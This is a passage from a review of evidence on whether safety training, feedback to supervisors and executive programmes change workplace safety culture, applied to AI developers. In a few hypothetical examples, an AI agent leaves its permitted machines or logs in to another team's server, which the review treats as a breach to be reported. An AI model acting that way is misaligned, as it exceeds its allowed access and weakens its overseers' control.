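A few of the hospital studies measured more than questionnaire answers, and some of them found shorter delays in care or fewer adverse events. In one study of a comprehensive programme, the rate of medical errors fell by almost three-quarters. But such results were the exception. Świtalski and colleagues also report a meta-analysis of nine studies of structured handovers, in which nurses pass on information about patients in a set format. Medication errors fell by a tiny 0.07 of a standard deviation, and there was no clear reduction in complications or other adverse events. Finn, Mellon and colleagues (2022) describe the link between safety-culture programmes and patient outcomes such as falls and readmissions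 as inconsistent in *What effect do safety culture interventions have on health care workers*, the plan for a further review.

Weak study designs probably made the hospital results look better than they were. Of the 33 studies, 27 compared scores before and after the programme, and only three were randomised. Two studies from the accident review show how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. In one, six metalworking firms received coaching and held meetings between managers and workers. Six of eight measures on a safety survey improved at these firms, but seven of the eight improved at firms without the programme. In the other study, falls became less common after safety training and coaching, but they declined even more in the control group.

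A count of significant results also does not measure how large the improvements were, because even a trivial rise in scores can be statistically significant if a hospital surveys enough people. Hospitals may also be less willing to write publicly about failed programmes. Świtalski and colleagues rate the studies as low quality and warn against drawing firm conclusions from them.

Another possible explanation is that team training works better than the courses in the accident review. It trains colleagues together and teaches them something they can use on the next shift, whereas a lecture mostly conveys facts. The Swedish results make this plausible, but the hospital studies cannot confirm it, because those that tested team training usually had weak designs and relied on surveys. To separate these explanations, a trial would need to randomly assign some wards to team training and measure errors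 as well as survey answers. Until then, the weak designs and the differences in what the studies measured seem enough to explain most of the conflicting results.

### Can a course teach people to speak up?

AI developers may care more about whether engineers raise concerns than about accidents. O'Donovan and McAuliffe's 2020 review covered 14 health-care programmes that tried to improve psychological safety or encourage staff to speak up. Psychological safety is the belief within a team that members can raise a problem or admit an error without being punished. The researchers doubted that education alone was enough and found programmes where leaders took part more promising.

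This makes sense, because a course can teach a nurse how to challenge a surgeon but can't control how the surgeon responds. Still, 14 varied programmes are too few to prove that the leaders made the difference. Staff may already find it easier to speak up in hospitals whose leaders attend such sessions.

### Phishing emails and licensing exams

Most people at AI developers work at desks, so evidence about office staff is especially relevant. Two studies of office staff had very different results.

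One discouraging study concerns phishing, in which attackers send fake emails to steal passwords or get into a company's systems. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Over eight months, they sent ten waves of simulated phishing emails. Employees in the training groups who clicked on a bad link saw a page that explained their mistake, while the control group saw only an error message. Trained employees failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The researchers also found no significant relation between how recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course and whether they fell for an email.

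One reason is that in most cases people spent a minute or less on the training page, and often they closed it at once. The content of the fake email had far more influence than the training on whether people clicked. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their email password, compared with about 30% for a supposed change to the holiday policy.

*Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) found a much larger effect among US investment advisers. In 2010, one of their qualifying exams cut its coverage of rules and ethics to make room for technical material. The study compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the earlier version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave employers involved in scandals, which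 suggests that they had learnt more than a list of rules.

Several things could explain the difference. Advisers had to pass the exam to qualify, so they had good reason to study, while hospital staff could close the training page and get back to work. The exam also came when many advisers were still learning what their profession considered acceptable. The behaviours differ too. People who click on phishing links have usually been fooled in a moment of inattention, and knowing about phishing does not keep them attentive all day. An adviser who sells a client an unsuitable product often has time to think about whether it is wrong.

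The contrast is also smaller than the figures make it look. If 4 in 100 advisers would otherwise commit misconduct, a reduction of a quarter means one fewer adviser in 100, or 1 percentage point, compared with 1.7 points in the phishing trial. The exam study was also a quasi-experiment, so advisers who qualified before 2010 may differ from later ones in ways that comparing advisers within the same employer did not account for.

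A short compulsory module at an AI developer is more like the phishing page than the exam. A closer equivalent to the exam would be a demanding test that researchers must pass before running agents with access to real systems. Even then, the finding about the exam would be more relevant to deliberate choices, such as whether to hide a failed test, than to slips of attention.

### What a course for everyone is good for

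A major bridge and tunnel project combined a safety campaign with feedback and awards for the safest site. Most workers knew about the campaign, but only 10% said they had changed their working habits. Injuries fell by about a quarter, though it is unclear from the study how much of the drop was due to the campaign, the awards or something else.

Awareness is sometimes enough, as when staff only need to know that a confidential reporting channel exists. A course can also give them a shared vocabulary. If one team calls an AI agent's unexpected login an incident and another calls it a bug, the company may not notice that both have seen the same thing. These benefits are modest, but a short module costs little.

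The evidence does not show that such a course will make people report a problem when doing so could harm their career, or keep them careful when a deadline is close. None of these studies tested whether training the whole workforce changes what executives decide about a release. Most compared trained staff with untrained staff, rather than companies that trained everyone with companies that trained a third of their staff, so they do not show how many people a course has to reach.

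Dyreborg and colleagues warn against concluding that training is useless. They consider it essential but think it does not work without other efforts. Hospital staff, for instance, had to learn how to use the safer needles, and injuries fell most where the old needles were gone.

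## Does changing how line managers act change their teams?

Edgar Schein's theory predicts that a research lead's reaction when an engineer reports a fault will matter more than a course on reporting faults. Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion in Israel, has tested a similar idea on factory supervisors. He and his colleagues find that when they try to change what supervisors talk about, the workers usually behave differently, though the studies are small and almost all concern physical work.

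### How staff work out what their manager wants

Nearly every company says it puts safety first, so staff learn little from hearing it again. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) argue, much as Schein does, that workers look instead at what their supervisor does when safety conflicts with another goal, usually speed. Because team members have similar conversations with their supervisor, they come to share a view of what earns approval, which forms part of the team's safety climate. Suppose a research lead has only ever asked when the test results will be ready. If she starts asking whether anything odd turned up, and keeps asking when the answer delays the work, her engineers will expect different things to earn approval, and their behaviour should change as a result.

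A change in how a manager acts can change the team only if staff notice it. A lead may believe she talks about safety constantly while her team hears only about deadlines, so Zohar and Polachek measure the message workers receive rather than the one the supervisor intended. They also think the message has to come up in everyday conversation, where staff can see repeatedly whether the supervisor sticks to it when work is busy. A general reminder to work safely at the end of a talk about output achieves little. It is more effective for a supervisor to mention the specific safety rule that applies to the job under discussion.

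Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, explain why workers need a supervisor's attention even though they are the ones who get hurt. Safe behaviour immediately takes time or effort or causes discomfort, while its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. A worker who leaves out his earplugs is more comfortable and notices no harm the next day, so he learns to keep leaving them out. Praise or disapproval from a supervisor is also immediate, and can outweigh the discomfort. Checks on AI models have the same problem, because most of them find nothing and an engineer who skips one usually faces no consequences.

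Surveys fit this account. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* found that teams had a better safety climate when their supervisors habitually gave safety priority, and that team members' agreement about the climate depended on how simple and consistent the supervisor's habits were. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) found that company-wide climate was related to workers' behaviour only through their own group's climate. Groups within one company also differed, because supervisors had some freedom in how they applied the official procedures. But careful workers may make it easier for a supervisor to insist on safety, so surveys cannot establish that the supervisor caused the difference.

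### Weekly feedback in a metal plant

Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tried to change supervisors' behaviour directly at a metal-processing plant. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their most recent exchange with their supervisor. Each week for eight weeks, the supervisors of 18 workgroups learned what share of these exchanges had concerned safety, while another 18 workgroups served as controls. The section managers above these supervisors saw the same figures and used them to tell the supervisors that safety was a high priority.

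The share of the exchanges that were about safety rose from 9% at the start to an average of 58%, and the share of workers who wore earplugs rose from 25% to 73%. Beckel and colleagues report that both were still at the higher level five months after the programme. Safety climate also improved in these groups, and minor injuries fell. In the control groups, supervisors talked about safety no more than before and the climate stayed the same.

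Beckel and colleagues say that injuries in the control groups rose significantly, whereas Zohar and Luria (2003) say that the control groups' results did not change. The groups with feedback improved either way, but if injuries did rise in the control groups, comparing the two sets of groups would make the programme look better than the fall in injuries alone would. Beckel and colleagues also class the study as a quasi-experiment rather than a randomised trial.

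The five-month result is less impressive because the section managers had learned to do the interviews themselves so that they could keep giving occasional feedback. The study suggests that the improvement can last in a plant that keeps some feedback going, but it doesn't show what would happen if the feedback stopped.

### Three more factories

Zohar and Luria (2003) repeated the programme at an oil refinery, a pasta and baked-goods plant, and a dairy, with 556 workers and 49 supervisors in all. Workers filled in a short form about their latest conversation with their supervisor, and the supervisors got feedback every two weeks for three months. Section managers told each supervisor how he compared with the others, expressed approval or disapproval, and agreed a goal for the next two weeks. Senior managers also received summaries. Trained observers recorded how often workers did things like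 use the wrong tools or leave oil on the floor.

In the refining section of the first plant, safety came up in about 35% of conversations at the start and about 70% four months after the programme ended. Unsafe acts fell from about 20% of observations to almost none. At the bakery, the share of conversations that mentioned safety rose from 54% to 68%. It started higher because a new majority owner had already been pressing for better safety. Unsafe acts there fell from 16% of observations to almost none.

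The dairy improved less. Safety talk rose from 15% of conversations to nearly 50%, but workers still behaved unsafely in about 30% of observations. They were especially reluctant to stop jamming doors open. With the doors kept shut, anyone with a cart or forklift had to stop to open the door and stop again to close it, many times a day. Zohar and Luria think supervisors' attention changed this behaviour least because changing it inconvenienced workers most. The dairy's managers also put less pressure on supervisors and asked them to improve quality at the same time, so the inconvenience may not explain the whole gap between the plants.

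These three studies are weaker evidence than the first one because Zohar and Luria describe no control groups. They report that unsafe acts fell as safety talk rose, and that the two were very strongly correlated. But any two things that change steadily over the same few months will correlate strongly, whatever caused the changes. Observers also visited each workgroup twice a week, and workers may have been more careful partly because they were being watched.

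### Coaching foremen on building sites

In a study published in 2010, Pete Kines and colleagues tried the method on Danish construction sites. The EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes the study in *Improving construction site safety through safety communication of foremen*. The researchers coached four foremen in eight sessions over 16 weeks and told them every two weeks how much of their talk with workers was about safety. Three other foremen served as controls and knew only that someone was measuring what they and their workers talked about. The researchers did not assign foremen to the two groups at random. They walked round the sites each week, made at least 100 observations, and noted whether railings, ladders, protective equipment and similar items met the requirements.

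At first, workers mentioned safety in 6% to 16% of their accounts of conversations with foremen. Safety talk then increased more than fourfold across the two coached groups combined, though only one showed a clear increase on its own. The share of observations that met the requirements rose by 7% in one coached group and 12% in the other. The control groups showed no clear change. EU-OSHA adds that the coached foremen did not talk less about production or quality.

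Some of these results fit the theory badly. Site safety improved even in the group where safety talk had not clearly increased, and safety climate improved in only one group, on one of seven measures. If foremen change behaviour by changing what workers think their foremen want, the climate should have changed more. With so few workers, the questionnaires may have missed a change. But the largest gains were in railings, coverings and walkways, and a foreman who has started to think about safety can have a missing railing put up without changing what workers think his priorities are.

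The method has also failed on building sites. Researchers coached the safety coordinators at three sites and gave them feedback on how often leaders there talked with workers about safety. They compared these sites with three others and, in more than 40,000 observations, found no clear improvement in either the sites' safety or how often leaders talked about it. One explanation is that the coordinators saw their job mainly as protecting the budget and schedule. If so, feedback may do little for people who don't see what it measures as part of their job.

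### A randomised test with 26 teams

Zohar and Polachek ran the most rigorous of these studies, at a company that built sections of large metal structures. The company had 364 manufacturing workers in 26 teams. A random number generator assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to a control group. One supervisor in the feedback group was about to retire and refused, so the researchers moved him to the control group and drew a replacement from it, which slightly weakens the randomisation.

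Students phoned workers at random times and asked about their last conversation with their supervisor. The workers rated how much he had seemed to value safety, speed and teamwork. Two graduate students, with about an hour's training, then showed each supervisor in the feedback group his team's average ratings as three bars on a chart. He chose where he wanted each bar to be next time, and the students gave no advice on how to get there. Each supervisor had two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, and his results stayed confidential.

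On a scale from 1 to 3, workers rated how much safety and speed seemed to matter to their supervisor. In the feedback group, the ratings rose from 1.84 to 2.78 for safety and fell from 2.27 to 1.41 for speed. The control group's ratings barely changed. The researchers collected the second ratings before the second session, so this change followed a single conversation of less than an hour.

The other outcomes come from questionnaires and inspections several weeks before and after the programme.

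| Outcome | Teams whose supervisors got feedback | Control teams |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 before, 3.93 after | 3.19 before, 3.29 after |
| Safe behaviour, as workers described their own (1 to 5) | 2.81 before, 3.20 after | 2.75 before, 2.93 after |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 before, 2.37 after | 2.73 before, 2.64 after |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 before, 7.79 after | 6.23 before, 6.09 after |

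The audit scores are the best evidence here. Two outside safety consultants inspected every team's work area without knowing which supervisors had received feedback, and they counted only hazards that the teams could control. Workers' self-reported behaviour improved much less, and it also improved in the control teams, perhaps because phone calls about safety made everyone think about it.

Even this study has weaknesses. Workers who reported that their supervisors pushed less for speed and that their workloads had fallen may also have produced less, and Zohar and Polachek give no output figures. Their paper also lists average teamwork ratings below 1 on a scale that starts at 1, so either the figures are wrong or they come from a calculation the paper doesn't explain. Zohar and Polachek planned to return after a year but had to cancel because the company changed owners, so the only evidence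 that the effects lasted comes from casual conversations with participants.

### Sending managers on a course

A company could instead teach managers about safety leadership in a classroom, which is simpler because nobody has to interview their staff. *Safety leadership* (Mullen and Kelloway, 2009) appears to report the study of health-care managers that Washburn describes. The study compared a safety workshop with a general leadership workshop and no workshop. Both workshops included lectures, discussions and goal-setting. Afterwards, managers who took the safety workshop had better attitudes to safety, more confidence and stronger intentions to promote it. Their staff reported a better safety climate than the staff of untrained managers did, but not a significantly better one than the staff of managers who took the general workshop.

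So the safety content may have added little to the effect of any decent leadership course. It is also unclear how reliable the result is, because descriptions of the study conflict. Washburn calls it a randomised trial, but Beckel and colleagues call it a quasi-experiment. Beckel and colleagues also say the workshop lasted half a day, while Schwatka and colleagues (2019) say it lasted a full day.

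Schwatka and colleagues tested a two-and-a-half-hour safety leadership course at twenty construction companies. It taught supervisors to lead by example, involve their teams, listen, coach people and recognise safe work. Two and four weeks later, supervisors understood these skills better and said they intended to use them more, but there was no measurable change among workers. The researchers did not measure what the supervisors did, so the supervisors may not have acted on their intentions, or they may have done so without workers responding. Interviews with workers, like those in Zohar's studies, would have shown which explanation was right.

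Leslie Hammer and colleagues tested a less direct approach in 2016. They trained nursing home supervisors to help staff who had trouble combining work with family life, on the theory that staff under less stress would follow safety rules more closely. Compliance was higher than at the start after six months, but not after twelve. Because the training was not a safety course, the study is better evidence of how quickly such effects can fade than of what safety courses can do.

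An earlier randomised trial by the same research group came closer to safety training. In *Effects of a Workplace Intervention Targeting Psychosocial Risk Factors*, Hammer, Truxillo and colleagues (2015) tested a programme among 264 construction workers at a city department. Supervisors took a computer course on supporting their workers' families and safety, followed by two weeks of behaviour tracking and a four-hour session with their teams. A year later, workers' blood pressure was better, but they did not report following safety rules more closely or doing more to promote safety.

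*Foremen's intervention to prevent falls and increase safety communication* (2016) describes a course with better results, eight hours of training for 84 foremen who built houses. Foremen and their crews both reported better communication and safer behaviour, and the improvement lasted six months. The course was much longer than Schwatka's and dealt with one hazard, falls, which gave foremen something definite to pass on. However, the researchers only compared surveys from before and after the course, which is a weak design.

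### Does feedback work better than instruction?

Programmes that gave managers repeated feedback on their own behaviour succeeded more often than short courses at changing what workers did. Most supervisors presumably know that they should talk about safety, but they might need feedback to learn that their workers hear about it in only one conversation out of ten.

But none of these researchers randomly assigned some managers to feedback and others to a course, so we can only infer the advantage of feedback from separate studies that differ in many other ways. The feedback programmes often included pressure from above. At the three factories in the 2003 paper, for example, supervisors knew that their boss would rank them against their colleagues every two weeks. A course might also have worked better if the managers' bosses had asked about it that often. Zohar and Polachek's study is the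 best evidence against this objection, because the feedback was private and the supervisors still changed. However, senior management had announced its support for the project at the opening meeting, which all 26 supervisors attended.

A Swedish programme for managers in a forestry company combined the two approaches. It included lectures over 14 days, an assessment of each manager's behaviour, and six days of feedback and practical help with a project each manager chose. Safety climate improved, but it is impossible to tell which part of the programme was responsible. Beckel and colleagues report that 79% of managers, but only 32% of employees, said the programme had made the workplace safer. A company that relied on managers' own accounts would therefore probably overestimate the programme's effect.

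The feedback studies are also few, and Zohar was an author of all the successful ones, including the Danish study, so there has been little independent replication. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) could list only eight earlier studies of programmes of this general type in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*. The number of supervisors matters more than the number of workers, because each supervisor affects a whole team. The Danish result is based on seven supervisors and the randomised trial's on 26. Dyreborg and colleagues, who looked at a wider set of studies, rated the effects of such programmes as modest over a short follow-up.

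Finally, most of the behaviour was easy to see. A supervisor can see whether a worker is wearing earplugs and react at once. In *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs*, Luria, Zohar and Erev (2008) found that these programmes worked better when supervisors could see their workers. The supervisors' attention led workers to work more safely, and seeing this encouraged the supervisors to keep going. A manager can't tell just by looking that an engineer has decided not to investigate a strange test score.

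Feedback to supervisors therefore seems more likely than a short course to improve visible everyday behaviour, but it is unproven for behaviour that a manager cannot easily observe. It also has the practical advantage of targeting few people. Zohar and Polachek targeted 13 supervisors and changed how about 180 people worked, with two student coaches and no course for the workers.

### What might this look like for a research lead?

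Nobody appears to have published a trial of this method with research leads at an AI developer, so the following version is an extrapolation from the factory studies.

Someone outside the team's chain of command would message a few of its members at random times each fortnight and ask about their latest work conversation with the lead. The interviewer would ask how important it seemed to the lead to catch errors, follow the safety procedures and finish quickly, and whether the lead wanted people to share problems with each other. Every few weeks, the lead would see the averages, compare them with the previous round and choose a target. In a team of six, people could guess who had said what, so the interviewer would have to combine several rounds before showing the lead anything.

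A lead who saw that her team heard only about speed might change how she sets a task. Instead of saying, "Run the agent tests by Thursday, and be careful," she could say that she wants the results by Thursday, that anyone who sees the agent leave its permitted machines should stop the run, and that she will explain the delay to the product team herself. Her staff would then wait to see what she does the first time someone stops a run. Thanking the engineer who stopped it would probably do more than criticising one who didn't. Matton and colleagues note in a paper on safety leadership that positive feedback has generally proved more effective than corrective feedback.

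The company would also need a replacement for the factory inspectors to find out whether the engineers' behaviour had changed. Reviewers who don't know which leads received feedback could check a sample of past test runs to see whether engineers had followed up suspicious scores, recorded unexpected behaviour and reported breaches. The lead could look at some of the same records each week, which would partly make up for being unable to see the work. Reading the team's private messages would produce more data, but it could easily make people stop writing down their doubts.

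It is harder to decide whether executives should see a lead's scores. Pressure from section managers may have helped make the programme work in Zohar's early studies. But a lead whose promotion depends on the score can raise it by mentioning safety in every conversation while still rewarding whoever finishes first. A sensible first trial would keep the scores private, as Zohar and Polachek did, and judge the results by the blind reviews.

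The example of the dairy workers and their doors suggests that the method would work least well where the safe action causes a delay that the manager can't remove. If an engineer's agent logs in to another team's server, feedback to the engineer's lead would probably do more to encourage a report than to get the run stopped. The lead can welcome the report, but stopping the run would still delay the work by a day.

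## Can executives and board members shift culture from the top?

A research lead usually can't move the release date that makes it so hard to stop a run, but executives can, and the board can tell them to. Several studies find that safer organisations have leaders who care more about safety. Far fewer researchers have tested whether a programme can make leaders care more about safety or act on that concern.

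### From the chief executive to the front line

*Safety in the C-Suite* (Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr, 2016) analysed surveys of 229 top managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 front-line employees at 54 organisations in Saskatchewan, Canada, collected between 2012 and 2015. Where top managers said their chief executive made safety a priority, supervisors reported a better safety climate across the organisation, and front-line employees said their supervisors supported safety more. Employees with supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries.

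Different groups described most of the links in this chain, so a few generally positive respondents could not have produced all of it. The evidence for the last link is weaker because the same employees reported both their supervisor's support and their own injuries, and a recent injury may well lower an employee's opinion of their supervisor.

*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) reports further, mixed results from the same project. In 65 organisations, the chief executive's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.33 with lost-time injuries (those that kept people off work), where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But in a larger set of 102 organisations, no measure of leadership was related to minor injuries. Only 31 organisations took part two years running. Among these, greater commitment from the chief executive in the first year was associated with fewer lost-time injuries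 in the second, but the association was not statistically significant.

Tucker concludes that top leaders "drive" safety, but surveys can't establish this. Having few injuries can make an organisation's chief executive look committed to safety, and a wealthy organisation can afford both good equipment and leaders with time for safety. The organisations also volunteered, and many had signed a public safety charter. When the researchers wrote to about a thousand others, only 1% responded.

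Even if chief executives do have this effect, the study doesn't show that training them would help, because nobody in it was trained. The committed leaders may have cared about safety for decades, perhaps because they once saw a colleague injured, and a two-day course may not produce the same concern. Tucker recommended developing and piloting a course for executives, which is a reasonable next step after finding a correlation.

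One finding suggests a remedy other than training. Some chief executives showed little ethical leadership, meaning that they rarely discussed values or asked what the right thing to do was. Their top teams still gave safety strong support if safety counted in senior managers' performance reviews. This is also only a correlation, but a board can change review criteria much more easily than a chief executive's character. In the 2013–14 survey, 64% of the chief executives said they already considered safety when they reviewed their senior managers. Some found it hard to measure anything except injuries. One said that customer service had long-standing targets, and that safety took time and money away from customer service.

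An AI developer would have the same difficulty, because a penalty for each reported incident would discourage reports. It could instead assess its head of research on whether her teams finished their safety tests before each launch and how quickly she dealt with the faults they found.

### Do better boards have fewer accidents?

Researchers can study how boards relate to safety at airlines, because investigators record serious accidents and commercial databases record who sits on the board. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) used such data on airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 to compare the number of accidents an airline had each year with the features of its board and chief executive the year before. It adjusted for the airline's finances and for conditions in its country. Airlines had fewer accidents when their directors had more qualifications and sat on fewer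 other boards, and when their chief executives had served longer.

These results are less solid than they sound. "More qualified" means that directors held more academic and professional qualifications, whether or not they related to aviation. The board data covered only 107 airlines, and accidents are so rare that there were fewer than 100 cases in which one of these airlines had an accident in a given year. Directors averaged 1.94 qualifications each in those cases, compared with 1.95 in years without accidents. The difference appears only after statistical adjustments, and the main estimate, taken literally, then implies that one more qualification per director goes with about 86% fewer accidents. Adjustments can uncover a real effect that simple averages hide, but an effect this large is hard to believe.

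Khadivar and colleagues also explain some results after the fact. They predicted that companies whose directors varied more in age would have fewer accidents, because those directors would be less likely to have close ties. They found weak evidence of the opposite, then described it as expected because directors of similar ages have fewer conflicts. Since their reasoning can explain either result, it doesn't help companies choose directors.

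The finding about chief executives has a similar problem. According to a summary by Corvinus University of Budapest, where one of the researchers works, a long-serving chief executive's knowledge of the company can make up for the drawbacks of routine. But a chief executive may also last longer because the airline has had no accidents. The researchers used the previous year's data partly to avoid this confusion. That helps if an accident is unexpected, but less if years of trouble at an airline cause both accidents and dismissals.

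None of this is evidence for training directors. If the findings are right, an airline should keep a good chief executive and appoint directors with stronger backgrounds and fewer other commitments, since training doesn't give a busy director more time to read safety reports.

### Executives on hospital wards

Researchers have run experiments on one kind of programme for senior leaders, the leadership visit. The idea comes partly from "management by walking around", a practice of managers at the computer company Hewlett-Packard. Hospitals in the US and UK adopted it widely in the 2000s after one health-care system reported that its safety climate had improved. Visits might work by letting executives learn about problems that never reach their office and by showing staff that someone powerful cares.

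Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, tested this at a large teaching hospital in Texas. They randomly assigned 11 of its 23 units to receive visits, with the other 12 as controls. A vice president or assistant vice president visited each of the 11 units three times, about four weeks apart, and talked with staff for 30 to 60 minutes. The executives asked about near misses, what was likely to harm the next patient, and what leadership could do to make the work safer. They promised that nobody would get into trouble for admitting an error.

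The visits had no detectable effect on safety climate. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units gave an average score of 78.3 out of 100, compared with 77.9 in the control units. The researchers found no effect on pharmacists, therapists or technicians either.

Thomas and colleagues were more encouraged by the results for nurses who remembered taking part. In the visited units, these 85 nurses averaged 81.0, while the 198 nurses in the control units who had not taken part averaged 74.9. They concluded that visits improve the attitudes of those who attend. However, this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation because attendance was voluntary, and nurses who already thought well of management may have been keener to meet a vice president. The control units averaged 77.9 overall, so the control nurses left out of the comparison must have averaged roughly 82, about as high as the nurses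 who attended. Some of those left out had attended a visit while working in another unit, and others weren't sure whether they had. Much of the gap may therefore come from unusually low scores in the comparison group.

The trial also tested whether a programme has to reach everyone. The researchers expected the effect to spread from the nurses who met an executive to those who didn't, and the executives asked each participant to tell two colleagues about the session. Only about a third of the nurses in the visited units recalled taking part, and the units as a whole did not clearly improve. Three short visits in about three months may have been too little for the effect to spread. But an AI developer shouldn't assume that a conversation between an executive and a few engineers will change how the whole team feels.

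### A larger trial finds that visits can backfire

A second trial, Tucker and Singer's *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2013), gave executives much more to do. It started with 92 randomly selected US hospitals and randomly chose 24 of them for an 18-month programme. (Anita Tucker, then at Harvard Business School, is not the Tucker who ran the Saskatchewan surveys.) Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the heads of medicine and nursing, each spent between half an hour and two hours watching different people work in the same part of the hospital. They then held an open meeting with staff about safety, discussed the problems with the area's manager and some of the staff, and decided what to do about them. Managers were supposed to tell staff what had changed. The cycle took about three months, and then the executives moved on to another area.

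Twenty of the 24 hospitals finished the programme according to the body of the paper, or 19 according to its abstract. Becker's Hospital Review's *In Hospitals, “Management by Walking Around” Can Do More Harm Than Good* reports that the final analysis compared 56 work areas in these hospitals with 138 in 48 control hospitals. Nurses rated their area's performance before and after the programme, and on average the programme made their ratings worse relative to the control hospitals.

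This is the best evidence on executive visits because the hospitals did not choose whether to have them, whereas earlier favourable reports came from places that chose to. In one group of seven hospitals that started visits, only two continued them for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, but nobody reported the climate at the other five. Another study found that climate worsened in two visited units of a veterans' hospital and held steady or improved in two units without visits. Beckel and colleagues cite a 2013 review that counted visits among the best-supported ways to improve hospital safety culture but also found that success depended heavily on context and organisational support.

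Tucker and Singer's trial has weaknesses too. Only 39% of the staff surveyed at the end replied, down from 52% at the start, and 20 of the 68 control hospitals dropped out. The trial also measured nurses' opinions rather than harm to patients. A nurse who has just spent an hour listing her ward's problems might rate it lower even if nothing has got worse. The programme would then look harmful when it had only made nurses more critical, which may even be useful.

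### Why did some visits help?

Tucker and Singer instead favour the explanation that the visits raised staff's hopes and management then let them down. The work areas recorded 1,245 safety problems, or about 22 each. No hospital could fix that many in three months. Staff who told the chief executive about a broken monitor and saw it stay broken could no longer assume that she didn't know about it, and they had reason to think that she didn't care.

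The programme had better results in areas where a larger share of the solved problems were easy. Concentrating on the problems with the highest value, which hospitals often calculate by multiplying severity by frequency, did not succeed, although Tucker and Singer had expected it to help just as much. They think easy problems led to more action, which gave staff practice in solving problems and showed them that speaking up was worthwhile. Small faults can also combine to cause a serious accident, so fixing many of them may prevent more harm than their individual scores suggest.

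Areas also did better when a senior manager was responsible for getting a problem solved. This makes sense because senior managers control budgets, can settle disputes between departments, and can release staff from their usual work. The finding fits Zohar's view that staff judge managers by what they do when safety conflicts with other goals.

But the researchers did not randomly assign hospitals to fix easy problems or to put executives in charge. Well-run hospitals may have done both, and might have improved anyway. Serious problems also take longer to solve, so 18 months may have been too short for work on them to show results. A Harvard School of Public Health press release on the study, *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm*, advises organisations to act on the problems they already know about rather than collect more reports than they can handle. The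 advice is sensible, though the evidence for it is only moderate.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer spends an afternoon with the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. The testers tell her that their machines keep crashing, nobody knows who signs off a failed test, and they get each new model only a week before launch. She can have the machines repaired within days and put someone in charge of sign-off by the end of the month. If she does, the testers will probably tell her more next time. The late access matters most, and she is one of very few people who can change it. If she fixes the machines but ignores the schedule, the team may be happier while release decisions stay as poorly informed as before.

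Neither hospital trial would have detected this, because the researchers asked staff what they thought and did not examine whether executives made different decisions after their visits. The trials are therefore evidence about everyday culture, but not about whether watching safety tests fail makes an executive more willing to delay a release.

### A programme for six hospital boards

One study, *Explaining organisational responses to a board-level quality improvement intervention* (Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2019), looked at what boards themselves did. It followed six health-service providers in England whose boards took part in a programme to improve how they oversaw the quality of care. Over 30 months, the researchers interviewed board members, watched board meetings and read documents.

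The six boards responded very differently to the same programme. Two changed how they worked in the way its designers had hoped, and a third adapted it to its own needs with good results. Two more went along with it for a while, but the programme had little connection to how they ran their organisations, and they stopped when it competed with other projects. The sixth used it to reinforce its existing focus on satisfying outside regulators.

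Jones and colleagues attribute the differences to two conditions. The successful boards already functioned reasonably well, and they had enough slack that directors had time to think and someone on the staff had time to carry out their decisions. Organisations in trouble had the least of both, so a board programme may help their boards least, despite their greater need.

The study covers only six cases and has no comparison group, so it cannot prove that these conditions made the difference. It also doesn't show whether patients were safer. It does show that sending a board on a programme guarantees very little. A developer rushing to match a rival's launch may have little of this kind of slack, and its directors could easily treat safety training as one more requirement. It might be wiser to first give the board a small staff of its own to follow up the questions directors learn to ask.

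### Training or personal accountability?

Training is based on the assumption that leaders would act differently if they knew more. They may instead know enough already but lack a strong personal reason to act. The UK took the second view in finance after the 2008 crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold any individual banker responsible for a bank's failures.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, and regulators later extended it to most other financial firms. It covers most of the workforce but puts by far the heaviest duties on a few senior managers. These managers need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must check every year that other staff whose jobs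 could do significant harm are fit for their roles. Basic rules of conduct cover nearly everyone else.

In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks and insurers, most of the firms and senior managers it heard from said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Clearer responsibilities could plausibly do this, since a manager who knows she will have to answer for a failure has good reason to ask about the risk beforehand.

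Still, this is much weaker evidence than a trial. Firms were giving their views to the regulator that supervises them, and few would want to say that its rules had changed nothing. There was also no comparable group of UK banks without the regime, and banks were adapting to many other post-crisis reforms at the same time. Managers may have learnt to document reasonable steps rather than to make better decisions, and it would be hard to distinguish the two by surveying those managers.

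Sanctions ranked low in Albarracín and colleagues' comparison, but the evidence came mostly from research on members of the public, who may doubt they will be caught. A bank executive's name is on the statement of responsibilities before anything goes wrong, so she can't easily claim afterwards that someone else was responsible.

The regime does not prevent every abuse at the top. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, more than £600,000 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. A course on how to treat whistleblowers might not have helped much, since the chief executive of a large bank presumably knew that he shouldn't try to identify one. The fine did at least show other chief executives that they could be personally penalised for doing so.

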